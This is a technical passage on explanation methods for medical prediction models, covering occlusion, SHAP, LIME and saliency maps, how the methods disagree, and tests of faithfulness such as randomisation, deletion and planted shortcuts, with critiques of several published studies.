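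These values depend partly on how the images were labelled and selected. Current or recent smoking was the most influential question, which the paper takes as a sign of biological plausibility. But the reference standard was the verdict of a specialist who also considered risk factors and patient history. The model could have learned that smoking makes disease more likely, or that it makes this specialist more likely to record an increased risk. Also, You and colleagues paired each questionnaire only with images whose label agreed with the patient's clinical finding. This excluded images of healthy areas in the mouths of patients with lesions, where the questionnaire would have been most misleading.

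### Occlusion and named regions

Regions of the image can serve as features instead. The simplest method is occlusion, which needs no access to the model's internals. The analyst covers each patch of the image in turn, reruns the model, and records how much the score falls. If covering the left temporal lobe lowers a patient's predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.58, the region's importance is 0.12. Replacing her MMSE score with a typical value and measuring the change in probability gives a number in the same unit, so both can go in one chart.

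The size and filling of the patch affect the result. A small patch may leave enough of a lesion visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one gives only a rough location. A black square on a chest radiograph can look like air, so it may add a false sign of disease as well as hide a real one. As with the baseline for integrated gradients, two fillings are worth trying, such as a blurred copy of the covered area and tissue from another patient.

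Occlusion can also miss regions that substitute for each other. Suppose a model adds 0.60 to the predicted risk if at least one hippocampus has shrunk. In a patient with shrinkage on both sides, covering only one hippocampus doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still visible. Covering both lowers the predicted risk by 0.60. SHAP, applied to the two regions, assigns 0.30 to each.

To compute SHAP values for anatomical regions, the analyst uses segmentation software to divide the scan into named structures. Each structure and each clinical variable counts as one feature, and SHAP compares the model's predictions for different sets of features, replacing those left out with values from baseline patients. Ten brain regions and seven variables form 131,072 possible sets, so in practice KernelSHAP would sample them. A single waterfall plot then shows "left hippocampus" and "MMSE"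 on the same scale. LIME similarly switches random combinations of regions on and off and fits a simple weighted model to the outputs, but unlike SHAP values, its numbers don't generally add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

These plots are probably the easiest for a clinician to read, but every error in the segmentation affects them. Like saliency maps, they don't show whether the hippocampus mattered because of its volume or its texture. Pasting one person's hippocampus into another's scan also creates edges that were absent from the training data.

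Developers can avoid the cutting and pasting by building the model on measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus in millilitres. Each measurement is then a named variable, so permutation importance and SHAP apply without special treatment. The model may lack information that the measurements leave out. It also has to be the model that makes the hospital's predictions, because explaining it doesn't explain a separate network that reads pixels.

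Methods that cover regions of an image take longer than methods that use gradients. In tests by Jin and colleagues on 3D brain scans, two gradient methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, took 0.6 seconds and about a minute per explanation. Among the methods that cover regions, KernelSHAP took about 3 minutes, LIME 6, occlusion 16, and another method of estimating Shapley values 34. These longer times may be acceptable for auditing a few hundred cases overnight, but not for a doctor waiting for a result.

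### Sixteen methods on brain MRI

Those timings come from a comparison of 16 explanation methods on networks that grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four kinds of MRI image. Radiologists don't give the four equal attention. One neurosurgeon in the study spent about 90% of their reading time on the contrast-enhanced images, where some features of the tumour show up best. An explanation therefore has to show which kind of image mattered and which part of it.

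Several methods ranked whole modalities fairly well. Jin and colleagues added up the positive values of each map by modality and compared the ranking with the Shapley values from their zeroing test. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for the gradient multiplied by the input, 0.73 for integrated gradients, and 0.27 for a method that removes features one at a time. These figures may understate how good the maps were, because the Shapley values describe the whole test set and the model may have used different modalities in different patients.

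Grad-CAM couldn't be used in this comparison because it produces one map for all four images. The network mixes the images in its first layer, and Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. KernelSHAP and feature permutation, as the researchers set them up, had the same limitation. Overlaying a Grad-CAM map on the contrast-enhanced image suggests a link to that image that the method can't establish.

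The finer detail was much less reliable. Jin and colleagues tested the maps on artificial tumours for which they knew which modality and region the network used. The best method scored 0.49 out of 1, and Grad-CAM scored 0.02. On real scans, they measured how well each map matched the tumour and the important modalities. The scores for correct and incorrect predictions overlapped so much that a sensible-looking map was a poor guide to whether the model was right. The six neurosurgeons who rated the maps still tended to assume that the explanations were faithful.

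The study covers one disease and two networks, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models. Its results suggest trusting the total importance of each modality more than the exact shape of a hot spot, and checking any hot spot that matters by altering that part of the image to see whether the prediction changes.

### Using a map to find a shortcut and an experiment to measure it

Developers looking for faults don't need the map and the importance score to share a scale. They can use the map to form a suspicion and an experiment to test it:

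1. Make maps for many patients and note which irrelevant regions keep lighting up.
2. Alter one such region, for example by erasing a hospital's marker, and record the change in the model's output.
3. Alter an unremarkable region of the same size, to see how much any edit would change the output.
4. Swap the suspicious region between patients with and without the disease.
5. Repeat this over the test set and measure the change in AUC.

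DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks trained on public collections in which the positive and negative radiographs came from different sources. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative radiographs, the predictions shifted. The maps alone could not have shown whether the letters affected the predictions or were only highlighted as an artifact of the mapping method.

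A clinical table makes this kind of test harder because it can contain the same shortcut as the image. Suppose the sickest patients have their radiographs taken in bed, with a portable machine that prints its name on the film, and the table records each patient's ward. Erasing the name may barely change the prediction, because the model can still identify these patients from the ward. Shuffling the ward values may also have little effect, because the name is still on the film. The developer has to erase the name and shuffle the ward values at the same time to measure how much the model relies on the shortcut.

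Some shortcuts, such as a scan's overall contrast, have no specific location in the image. Brima and colleagues processed ADNI and OASIS-3 scans in the same way but did not correct for differences in contrast between scanners. A network could use overall contrast to guess where a scan came from, and therefore how likely the person is to be ill. A heat map would still highlight some part of the brain. To test for this shortcut, a developer could adjust the contrast of the OASIS-3 scans to match ADNI and rerun the model. If the diagnoses change, the model is responding to the scanner as well as to the patient.

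## What to do when explanation methods disagree on medical data

Two explanation methods applied to the same model often give different answers. SHAP might rank blood pressure first and permutation importance might rank it last, or two saliency maps might highlight different parts of the same lung. The apparent size of the disagreement depends partly on how it is measured, because two explanations can match closely by one measure and contradict each other by another.

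### How to measure agreement

Suppose two methods explain the same patient's risk score.

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| Blood pressure | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Age | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Creatinine | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Heart rate | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Temperature | +0.01 | +0.05 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k inputs with the largest scores, ignoring sign, that two lists have in common. Method A's top three are lactate, blood pressure and age, and method B's are lactate, creatinine and blood pressure. They share two, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either list. Here that gives 2/4, or 0.5, so a reader needs to know which measure a paper uses.

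Sign agreement counts a shared input only if both methods give it the same direction. Blood pressure raises the risk according to method A and lowers it according to method B, so only lactate counts and the sign agreement is 1/3.

Rank correlation compares the whole order. With n inputs, no ties, and d as the difference between an input's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

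Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The squared differences in rank here add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. By this measure the two methods agree rather well, even though they contradict each other about blood pressure, because the ranks reflect only the size of each number and ignore its sign.

The usual measure of agreement between heat maps is intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index for pixels. The analyst keeps the part of each map above a threshold, then divides the area where the two parts overlap by the total area they cover. If each part has 20 pixels and they share 10, the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33.

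All of these overlaps need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random rankings of six inputs share half of their top three on average. Two heat maps have an IoU of about 0.11 if each keeps a random fifth of the image, and about 0.67 if each keeps a random four fifths. A low threshold can therefore make maps look consistent because they cover most of the image.

### The disagreement problem

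Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought raw values from different methods can't be compared directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. These interviewees instead compared the top inputs, their order and their signs. The researchers used the answers to develop six measures of agreement, including top-k overlap, sign agreement and rank correlation.

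They then ran six explanation methods on models that predict reoffending, credit risk, news topics and the contents of photographs. None of the data was medical. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Agreement looked somewhat better when measured by the overlap between the methods' top-five inputs, but the data had only seven inputs, so any two top-five lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists share 71% on average.

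With photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on what they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same outlined regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, so their exact order may mean little, and two maps that look alike can still have a low rank correlation. For a scan, comparing regions probably makes more sense than comparing single pixels.

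Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recently it came out, and about another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

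Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is risky in medicine because the most plausible one may not reflect how the model works. With the pneumothorax model, clinicians choosing this way would discard the map that highlights the chest drain.

### Agreement and disagreement in medical studies

Methods do sometimes agree on medical data. In the thyroid study, SHAP rankings from two tree-based models correlated at 0.71 and 0.77 with the coefficients of a logistic regression. All three models used the same 12 clinical predictors and had AUCs between 0.838 and 0.844, so they may have learned similar things. The comparison still mixes differences between the models with differences between the measures of importance.

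The difference in measures alone could explain part of the remaining gap. Fernández Alba and colleagues ranked standardized coefficients, where each coefficient β is multiplied by the standard deviation of its input. For a yes-or-no sign that half of patients have, the result is 0.5|β|, the same as the mean absolute SHAP value in a linear model. For a sign that 3% have, the standardized coefficient is 0.17|β| and the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.06|β|. The two rankings could therefore differ even for a single linear model, with no error in either. The researchers also computed SHAP values for the logistic regression itself, so the models can be compared by the same measure.

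*Assessment of Self-Reported Executive Function in Patients with Irritable Bowel Syndrome* (Lundervold, Hillestad and colleagues, 2023) compared permutation importance and SHAP on a model that separates 44 patients from 22 healthy people by their answers to a questionnaire about memory, planning and self-control. Both methods ranked working memory first, followed by planning, emotional control and inhibition, but permutation importance gave less weight to organization than SHAP did. The researchers computed both rankings on the training data, so a chance pattern the model had memorized could have raised the same variable in both.

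Agreement may also vary with the difficulty of the case. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applied five explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and occlusion, to a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories without being trained for the task. It used the Jaccard index to measure overlap among the 20 words or word fragments that each method scored highest. The methods agreed more in clearly defined categories, where the model was accurate, than in ambiguous ones, where it did worse.

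This suggests that disagreement could be a warning about a prediction. But five categories are a small sample, and the pattern could also have a harmless cause. When many words each contribute a little, small differences between methods are enough to change the top 20.

For heat maps, even a comparison between models can depend on the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They made maps at epochs 8 and 19 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and kept only the areas above 20% of each map's scale. They calculated the IoU (the area of overlap divided by the total area covered) between each image's two maps. To exclude changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images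 that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

| Average IoU between earlier and later map | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so the paper goes too far in calling this a complete reversal. The choice of method made a bigger difference for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's stability figure was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

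These numbers measure how much each map changed during training, not how faithful it was. Between the two points, Elangovan and Ting unfroze layers of the networks and trained them further, and the AUCs rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99. The networks may have begun to use other parts of the image, and if so, a faithful map should change. The numbers also don't measure how much a LayerCAM map overlaps with a Grad-CAM++ map of the same radiograph. They support the paper's main claim, that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the method, since a vendor could otherwise publish 0.777 for InceptionV3 and leave out 0.643.

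### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That is often true, but some conflicts come from the way someone ran the methods, and an analyst can find and remove those. It makes sense to check for mismatches before blaming a method:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same model, the same class and the same quantity, in the same units. One may describe a probability and the other log-odds, or one may keep signs that the other drops.
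2. Run both on the same patients. A SHAP plot for one patient and a permutation ranking for a cohort can differ without any conflict, so average the absolute SHAP values over that cohort before comparing.
3. Give both the same baseline, if both need one. Integrated gradients against a black image and SHAP against average patients explain different gaps.
4. Group inputs that carry the same information and recompute. Methods can split credit between duplicates differently, as with the two copies of one laboratory value, so a conflict that disappears after grouping was only about the split.
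5. Separate measured values from imputed ones, which are values that someone filled in because the real ones were missing. Recompute each explanation using only patients whose value was measured.
6. Repeat each method with new random samples, and resample the patients. If two runs of LIME correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 between LIME and SHAP shows very little.
7. If the conflict remains, suspect a faulty method or faulty code. Running both on a simple model with a known answer, such as a logistic regression on the same table, can expose a programming error.

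On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input. But the plain gradient and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. This pattern, one of the clearest they found, probably arises because the two pairs of methods measure different quantities.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age and 0.20 for a positive test. The test ranks first by gradient, with 0.20 against 0.01 for age. For a patient who is 30 years older than the baseline and has a positive test, age ranks first by integrated gradients, with 0.30 against 0.20 for the test. The rankings differ because the gradient measures how much the risk changes per unit of an input, while integrated gradients measure how much each input contributed to the difference between the patient's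 risk and the baseline risk.

Sampling noise is a less likely cause of disagreement on the reoffending data, because Krishna and colleagues computed KernelSHAP from all 128 subsets of the seven inputs and increased the number of LIME samples until the values settled.

### High blood pressure in 353,680 records

A study of diabetes prediction shows what these checks can uncover. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a telephone survey. Only age and body mass index appear in both sources. For the other ten variables, the researchers filled in the missing values with the median. Their main model, an ensemble, uses a logistic regression to combine the outputs of a random forest and two other tree-based models. The paper gives these ranks:

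| Variable | Source | SHAP | LIME | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Survey | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Body mass index | Both | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| High cholesterol | Survey | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Age | Both | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| HbA1c | Clinical | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Blood glucose | Clinical | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Physical activity | Survey | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Smoking | Survey | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fruit | Survey | 9 | 10 | 5 |
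| Vegetables | Survey | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Hypertension | Clinical | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Heart disease | Clinical | 12 | 4 | 3 |

People reported high blood pressure by telephone, whereas hypertension is a recorded diagnosis. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over two to three months and, like glucose, is one of the tests that define diabetes.

The squared differences between the SHAP and permutation importance ranks add up to 412, which gives a rank correlation of −0.45 after a correction for ties, close to the paper's −0.456. The other two correlations don't match the ranks in the table. The correlation between SHAP and LIME should be 0.11, but the paper reports 0.24, and the one between permutation importance and LIME should be −0.30, but the paper reports +0.15. The paper's p-values fit the correlations calculated from the table, so those two published correlations are probably mistakes.

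Kishore and Navaneethan caution that none of the correlations is statistically significant with 12 variables. But these are all the variables the model has, not a sample from a longer list, so it would be more useful to resample the patients and see whether the correlation stays negative.

According to the paper's data tables, the survey supplied 253,680 of the 353,680 records, or 71.7%. High blood pressure comes from the survey, so it was measured in those records and imputed in the other 28.3%. The paper reverses these proportions when it explains the variable's low permutation rank by saying that it was constant in 71.7% of the test set, so shuffling it changed nothing.

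The explanation fits HbA1c and glucose better, since those were constants in 71.7% of records, but it is still incomplete. If 71.7% of values are the same constant, shuffling leaves the constant in place for only about 51% of patients (0.717 × 0.717). About 20% have a real value replaced by the constant, another 20% have the constant replaced by another patient's real value, and 8% have one real value replaced by another. If the model relied heavily on HbA1c wherever it was available, shuffling should have noticeably reduced its performance.

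The paper attributes the top place in the SHAP ranking to an interaction between high blood pressure, high cholesterol and hypertension. But no record contains measured values for all three, because hypertension comes only from the clinical records and the other two only from the survey. The paper nevertheless suggests telling clinicians that high blood pressure matters for a patient because it occurs together with the other two. A doctor could easily believe this explanation, even though the model could not have learned it from the data.

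The SHAP ranking and the permutation scores could also disagree because they describe different models. The paper's algorithm computes SHAP on the random forest alone, which has the smallest weight in the ensemble. The ranking may come from that calculation, and the permutation scores from the whole ensemble. The random forest's coefficient is −1.05 in one table and +0.53 in the discussion. If the negative value is right, an input that raises the forest's score would lower the ensemble's score when the other two models' outputs stay the same.

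High cholesterol, age or body mass index could also make up for the lost information when someone shuffles high blood pressure. The gap may also be smaller than it looks from the ranks. The paper describes the permutation scores of HbA1c and glucose, which rank seventh and eleventh, as near zero, so the features between them must be near zero too. High blood pressure ranks twelfth, so it scored no higher than glucose, and the order of the lower half of that ranking may be mostly noise.

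A fair comparison would run both methods on the whole ensemble, using only the survey respondents, and would test high blood pressure and high cholesterol first separately and then as a group. If SHAP still ranked high blood pressure first and permutation importance still ranked it last, the conflict would be real and would need explaining.

### When both answers are right

Some conflicts survive every check because the methods measure different things. The simplest case is a model that uses a variable with no value for prediction. Suppose the true risk is 0.14 for patients with normal lactate and 0.44 for patients with raised lactate. In the training data, patients with even record numbers happened to do worse, and the model learned this accident:

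risk = 0.10 + 0.30L + 0.08W

L is 1 if a patient's lactate is raised, and W is 1 if their record number is even. Among new patients, half have raised lactate and half have an even record number. W is unrelated to lactate or to the outcome.

With the population as the baseline, the SHAP value of the record number W is +0.04 when W is even and −0.04 when it is odd, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.04, compared with 0.15 for lactate. SHAP correctly shows that the record number affects every prediction.

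The permutation importance of W on new patients is zero on average. Shuffling W replaces random values with other random values that are equally unrelated to lactate and the outcome, so the expected performance is the same by any metric. A single shuffle in one test set might give a number slightly above or below zero.

| Question | Calculation | Answer for W |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it move the predictions? | Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.04 |
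| How much does performance drop when it is shuffled? | Permutation importance on new patients | 0 on average |
| Would the predictions be better without it? | Set W to 0.5 for everyone | Yes, the mean squared error falls by 0.0016 |

The last row shows that setting W to its average makes every prediction equal to the true risk, so W was making the predictions less accurate. Neither method reports this. Permutation importance can't show it, because shuffled noise adds as much error as the original noise.

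A variable with a high SHAP rank but almost no permutation importance on new patients is worth investigating. It may be noise, or the model may be getting the same information from a correlated input when the variable is shuffled. Shuffling the two inputs together can show which explanation is right.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably show how a model's output would respond if an input changed, although people often use them for this. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution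 depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user wants to decide, from the attributions alone, whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower a patient's score. A good rule should recognize both models in which the score would rise and models in which it would fall. The theorem concerns the rule's worst performance over all models of a given type. If that type is flexible enough, the rule's guaranteed sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

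Suppose a model's only input is lactate, and it predicts a risk of 0.10 at the baseline lactate of 1 and 0.40 at the patient's lactate of 4. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, 0.30, to lactate. The attribution is the same whether the risk is still rising at 4 or peaked at 3 and is now falling, so it doesn't indicate whether a small increase in lactate would raise or lower the risk. This remains true if the model adds separate functions of other inputs, because a method that also satisfies linearity still attributes 0.30 to lactate.

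The conditions are mild. The inputs must be able to vary continuously around the patient's values, the baseline must include values further away, and the models must be flexible enough for their outputs to vary freely in between, as ordinary neural networks are.

Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical trials study that inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. That inference is not valid in general, because effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero, as they did for age in the alarm example.

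The theorem leaves several things open:

- For a linear model, the attributions do show how the output responds.
- For a very small change, the plain gradient gives the answer directly, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.
- Extra assumptions about the data or the training could rule out the troublesome models.
- Running the model again on altered inputs works for any model. To learn what a lactate of 3 would do to this patient's predicted risk, an analyst can enter 3.

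The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained clinical model may behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report that these methods can fail on average, both in theory and in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related proof that doesn't need complicated functions. It shows that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make attributions that score inputs one at a time fail, and it suggests scoring whole groups instead.

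Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues when they cite it as making disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable. In the example above, SHAP and integrated gradients agree when they use the same single baseline. Both give lactate 0.30, and neither shows whether the risk is rising or falling.

### Averaging the methods or reporting them separately

Averaging makes sense when the numbers estimate the same quantity. Ten runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples all estimate the same Shapley values, so their average is more accurate than one run, and their spread shows how much the results vary with the sampling.

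Averaging ranks across different methods is harder to justify. In the diabetes study, high blood pressure ranks 1st, 8th and 12th, an average of 7.0. Smoking ranks 8th, 7th and 7th, an average of 7.3. A combined list would put them side by side, although the methods rank smoking almost the same and differ by up to 11 places on high blood pressure. The average also depends on the choice of methods. For example, including both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad counts sensitivity twice.

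Elangovan and Ting also object to averaging methods that disagree. They would rather developers look, before deployment, for models whose explanations are stable under several methods. That could be a useful test of stability, but a model can pass it with maps that are consistently wrong.

Reporting each method's results separately preserves the information in them, as long as the report explains what each method measures. But it can also produce too many warnings. Kishore and Navaneethan propose showing SHAP and permutation importance together and flagging every variable whose ranks differ by more than three places. By their account, every patient without the two blood tests, about 72% of the total, would get at least one flag. Warnings this common give a doctor little help with an individual patient.

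I would choose the method based on the question, before seeing the results. I would use permutation importance on data from new patients to show a committee which inputs the model's performance depends on, and SHAP to explain one patient's score. I would put the results of a second method beside the first in the technical report and trace the cause of any conflict as far as possible.

### Why agreement is not proof

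Two methods can agree because of how they are defined. If a model sums a separate function of each input, every complete and linear method gives the same attributions for the same baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the clinical variables almost identically in the Alzheimer's study, but this agreement adds little evidence if the network came close to summing the variables' separate effects.

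Methods can also share a weakness, as LIME and KernelSHAP did when Slack and colleagues fooled both. Even two faithful methods will agree when a model relies on a shortcut or a leaked answer, so agreement between methods did not show that the ovarian cancer model was sound.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. Users may then see fewer conflicting plots, but the agreement partly reflects the training objective, so it is much less useful as a check on the explanations.

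Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. If the chest drain is highlighted by both a gradient map and an occlusion test, that is better evidence than if it is highlighted by two gradient maps.

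## How to test whether an explanation reflects the model

Two methods can agree and still misdescribe the model, so an explanation needs testing against the model. In *Evaluating Explainability*, FDA researchers Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose four criteria for explanations displayed by medical devices: consistency (how much they vary between similar inputs), plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. Analysts instead change something whose effect on a faithful explanation they can predict, then check for that effect.

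Randomising the model should be the first test, because an output can be perfectly repeatable without depending on the model. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image, often produces output that looks like a saliency map. This output is identical on every run, so it would do perfectly on a test of repeatability. It also stays the same when the model is randomised, which shows that it takes no account of the model.

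### Randomise the weights, then the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests. The test on the weights has four steps:

1. Make maps for a set of images with the trained network, always for the same class.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and make the maps again.
3. Work back through the network, one layer at a time, until it retains nothing it learned.
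4. At each stage, measure how similar the maps are to the originals.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputing the maps. If a map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. In experiments on photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, did not.

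With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixel attributions no longer matched the original map. The attributions scale with each pixel's difference from the baseline, so bright structures stand out against a black baseline whatever the weights.

In the label test, the analyst shuffles the diagnoses among the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized the shuffled diagnoses. This network has learned nothing useful about the disease, so its maps should differ from the real model's.

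Passing a randomisation test shows only that the explanation method responds to the model's weights or the training labels. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless image would also pass.

The result also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than typical maps of two different patients. Guided backpropagation passed for both diseases, while the plain gradient passed only for pneumonia. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both methods passed.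 A hospital should therefore run the test on its own kind of image instead of relying on published results.

SHAP explanations can stay the same when the model changes, for the same reason as integrated gradients. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the input and its average. If a patient's lactate is far above average and every other input is close to average, lactate will rank first with almost any coefficients. Comparing signed SHAP values across many patients avoids this problem.

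For permutation importance, the analyst can refit the model on shuffled outcomes 100 times and compute the importances on held-out patients with their real outcomes, which should scatter around zero. If lactate's importance in the model trained on real outcomes lies within that scatter, the importance is only weak evidence that performance depends on lactate. SHAP values may not shrink towards zero in this test, because a model that has memorized shuffled outcomes still uses its inputs.

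### Delete or insert the highest-ranked inputs

In a deletion test, the analyst covers the 5% of the image that the saliency map ranks highest, then the top 10%, and so on, and records the model's output each time. The analyst then repeats the test with randomly chosen areas of the same size and shape. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the highest-ranked areas first. If the map is faithful, following its ranking should lower the output faster in the deletion test, and raise it faster in the insertion test, than choosing areas at random.

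*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for medical imaging students, ran a deletion test on a small network that detects pneumonia in children's radiographs. The score is the area under the curve of predicted probability as parts of the image are deleted, and lower is better. For one image, occlusion scored 0.59, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all scored about 0.99 or higher.

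The probability barely fell however much of the image the notebook deleted. Those four maps may have been poor, but the result suggests that the network also classifies a nearly blank grey image as pneumonia. Deletion can't separate good maps from bad ones in that case, so it's worth checking the model's output for a blank image first. Occlusion also had an advantage, because it covers patches with the same grey that deletion uses. The notebook did not include a random ranking for comparison.

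Random masks can outscore established saliency methods in an insertion test. In 2024, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reported a test that restored sharp pixels to blurred images and tracked the predicted probability. On more than 1,300 brain MRI images, random masks scored 0.705, while the best established method, Score-CAM, scored 0.579. On chest radiographs, random masks scored 0.683 and only two of seven methods did better. Integrated gradients scored 0.711 and a variant of it scored 0.735.

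The paper suggests that random masks may keep critical regions by chance, and calls the measure unstable. Chance seems an unlikely explanation over so many images. The scattered sharp pixels in a random mask may instead give the network a rough view of the whole brain, while a map that restores one region leaves everything else blurred. When measured by accuracy instead of probability, Score-CAM scored highest on brain MRI with only 0.084, and most other methods scored close to zero. The result casts doubt on both the maps and the test, and we can't tell from these figures which is more at fault.

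The ROAR benchmark removes the top-ranked inputs and retrains the network, so that it isn't tested on partly covered images unlike those it was trained on. Many popular methods did no better than random on this benchmark, as Elangovan and Ting recount. But a retrained network can learn to use whatever inputs remain, so the benchmark measures the information in the removed inputs more than the original network's use of them.

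For tabular data, the analyst takes the three inputs that SHAP ranks highest for a patient, replaces them with values from other patients, and compares the change in prediction with the change from replacing three random inputs. SHAP values are calculated from the same kind of replacement, so passing the test with the baseline patients used for SHAP mostly confirms that the code works. Using different baseline patients makes the test harder. For permutation importance, the analyst can shuffle the top five variables together and compare the loss of performance with the loss from shuffling random groups of five.

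### Plant a shortcut

The correct explanation for a real model's output is not known, so an analyst can test an explanation method by planting a shortcut. The analyst marks the training images in a way that gives away the diagnosis, trains a network on them, and checks whether the explanation method finds the mark.

*When Explanations Lie* put a bright square in the top left corner of radiographs with pneumonia and in the bottom right corner of normal ones. The new network was 100% accurate on marked test images and 67% accurate on unmarked ones, so it clearly relied on the squares. This check has to come before the maps, because a method can't find a shortcut that the network ignored. For one image with pneumonia, the share of each map inside the square was:

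| Method | Share of the map inside the square |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% |
| Plain gradient | 26% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did barely better than an evenly coloured map. According to the notebook, this is because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Occlusion's perfect score overstates how well it works, because its covering patch was exactly the size of the square.

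If a method finds the square, it can detect a shortcut of that size and brightness in a network trained for the test. The network in clinical use may still have shortcuts, and the method may miss fainter ones. Repeating the test with squares of several sizes and in several positions gives a rough idea of what the method would miss.

The same test works on tabular data. The analyst adds a meaningless column, such as the version number of a form, and makes it match the outcome in 95% of training patients. If the model uses the column, SHAP should rank it highly. Permutation importance should too, but only when it is calculated on patients in whom the column still matches the outcome.

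### Simulate patients with a known risk formula

With tabular data, the analyst can choose the whole risk formula. The usual approach keeps real patients' inputs, to preserve the correlations between them, and simulates new outcomes from the formula. Explanations of a model trained on those outcomes should closely match the formula.

An invented example shows how that last step can mislead. The inputs are raised lactate (L), low blood pressure (H) and an even record number (W). Each applies to half of patients, independently of the others.

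True formula: risk = 0.10 + 0.30L + 0.10H

Trained model: risk = 0.10 + 0.24L + 0.10H + 0.06W

| | L | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, true formula | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
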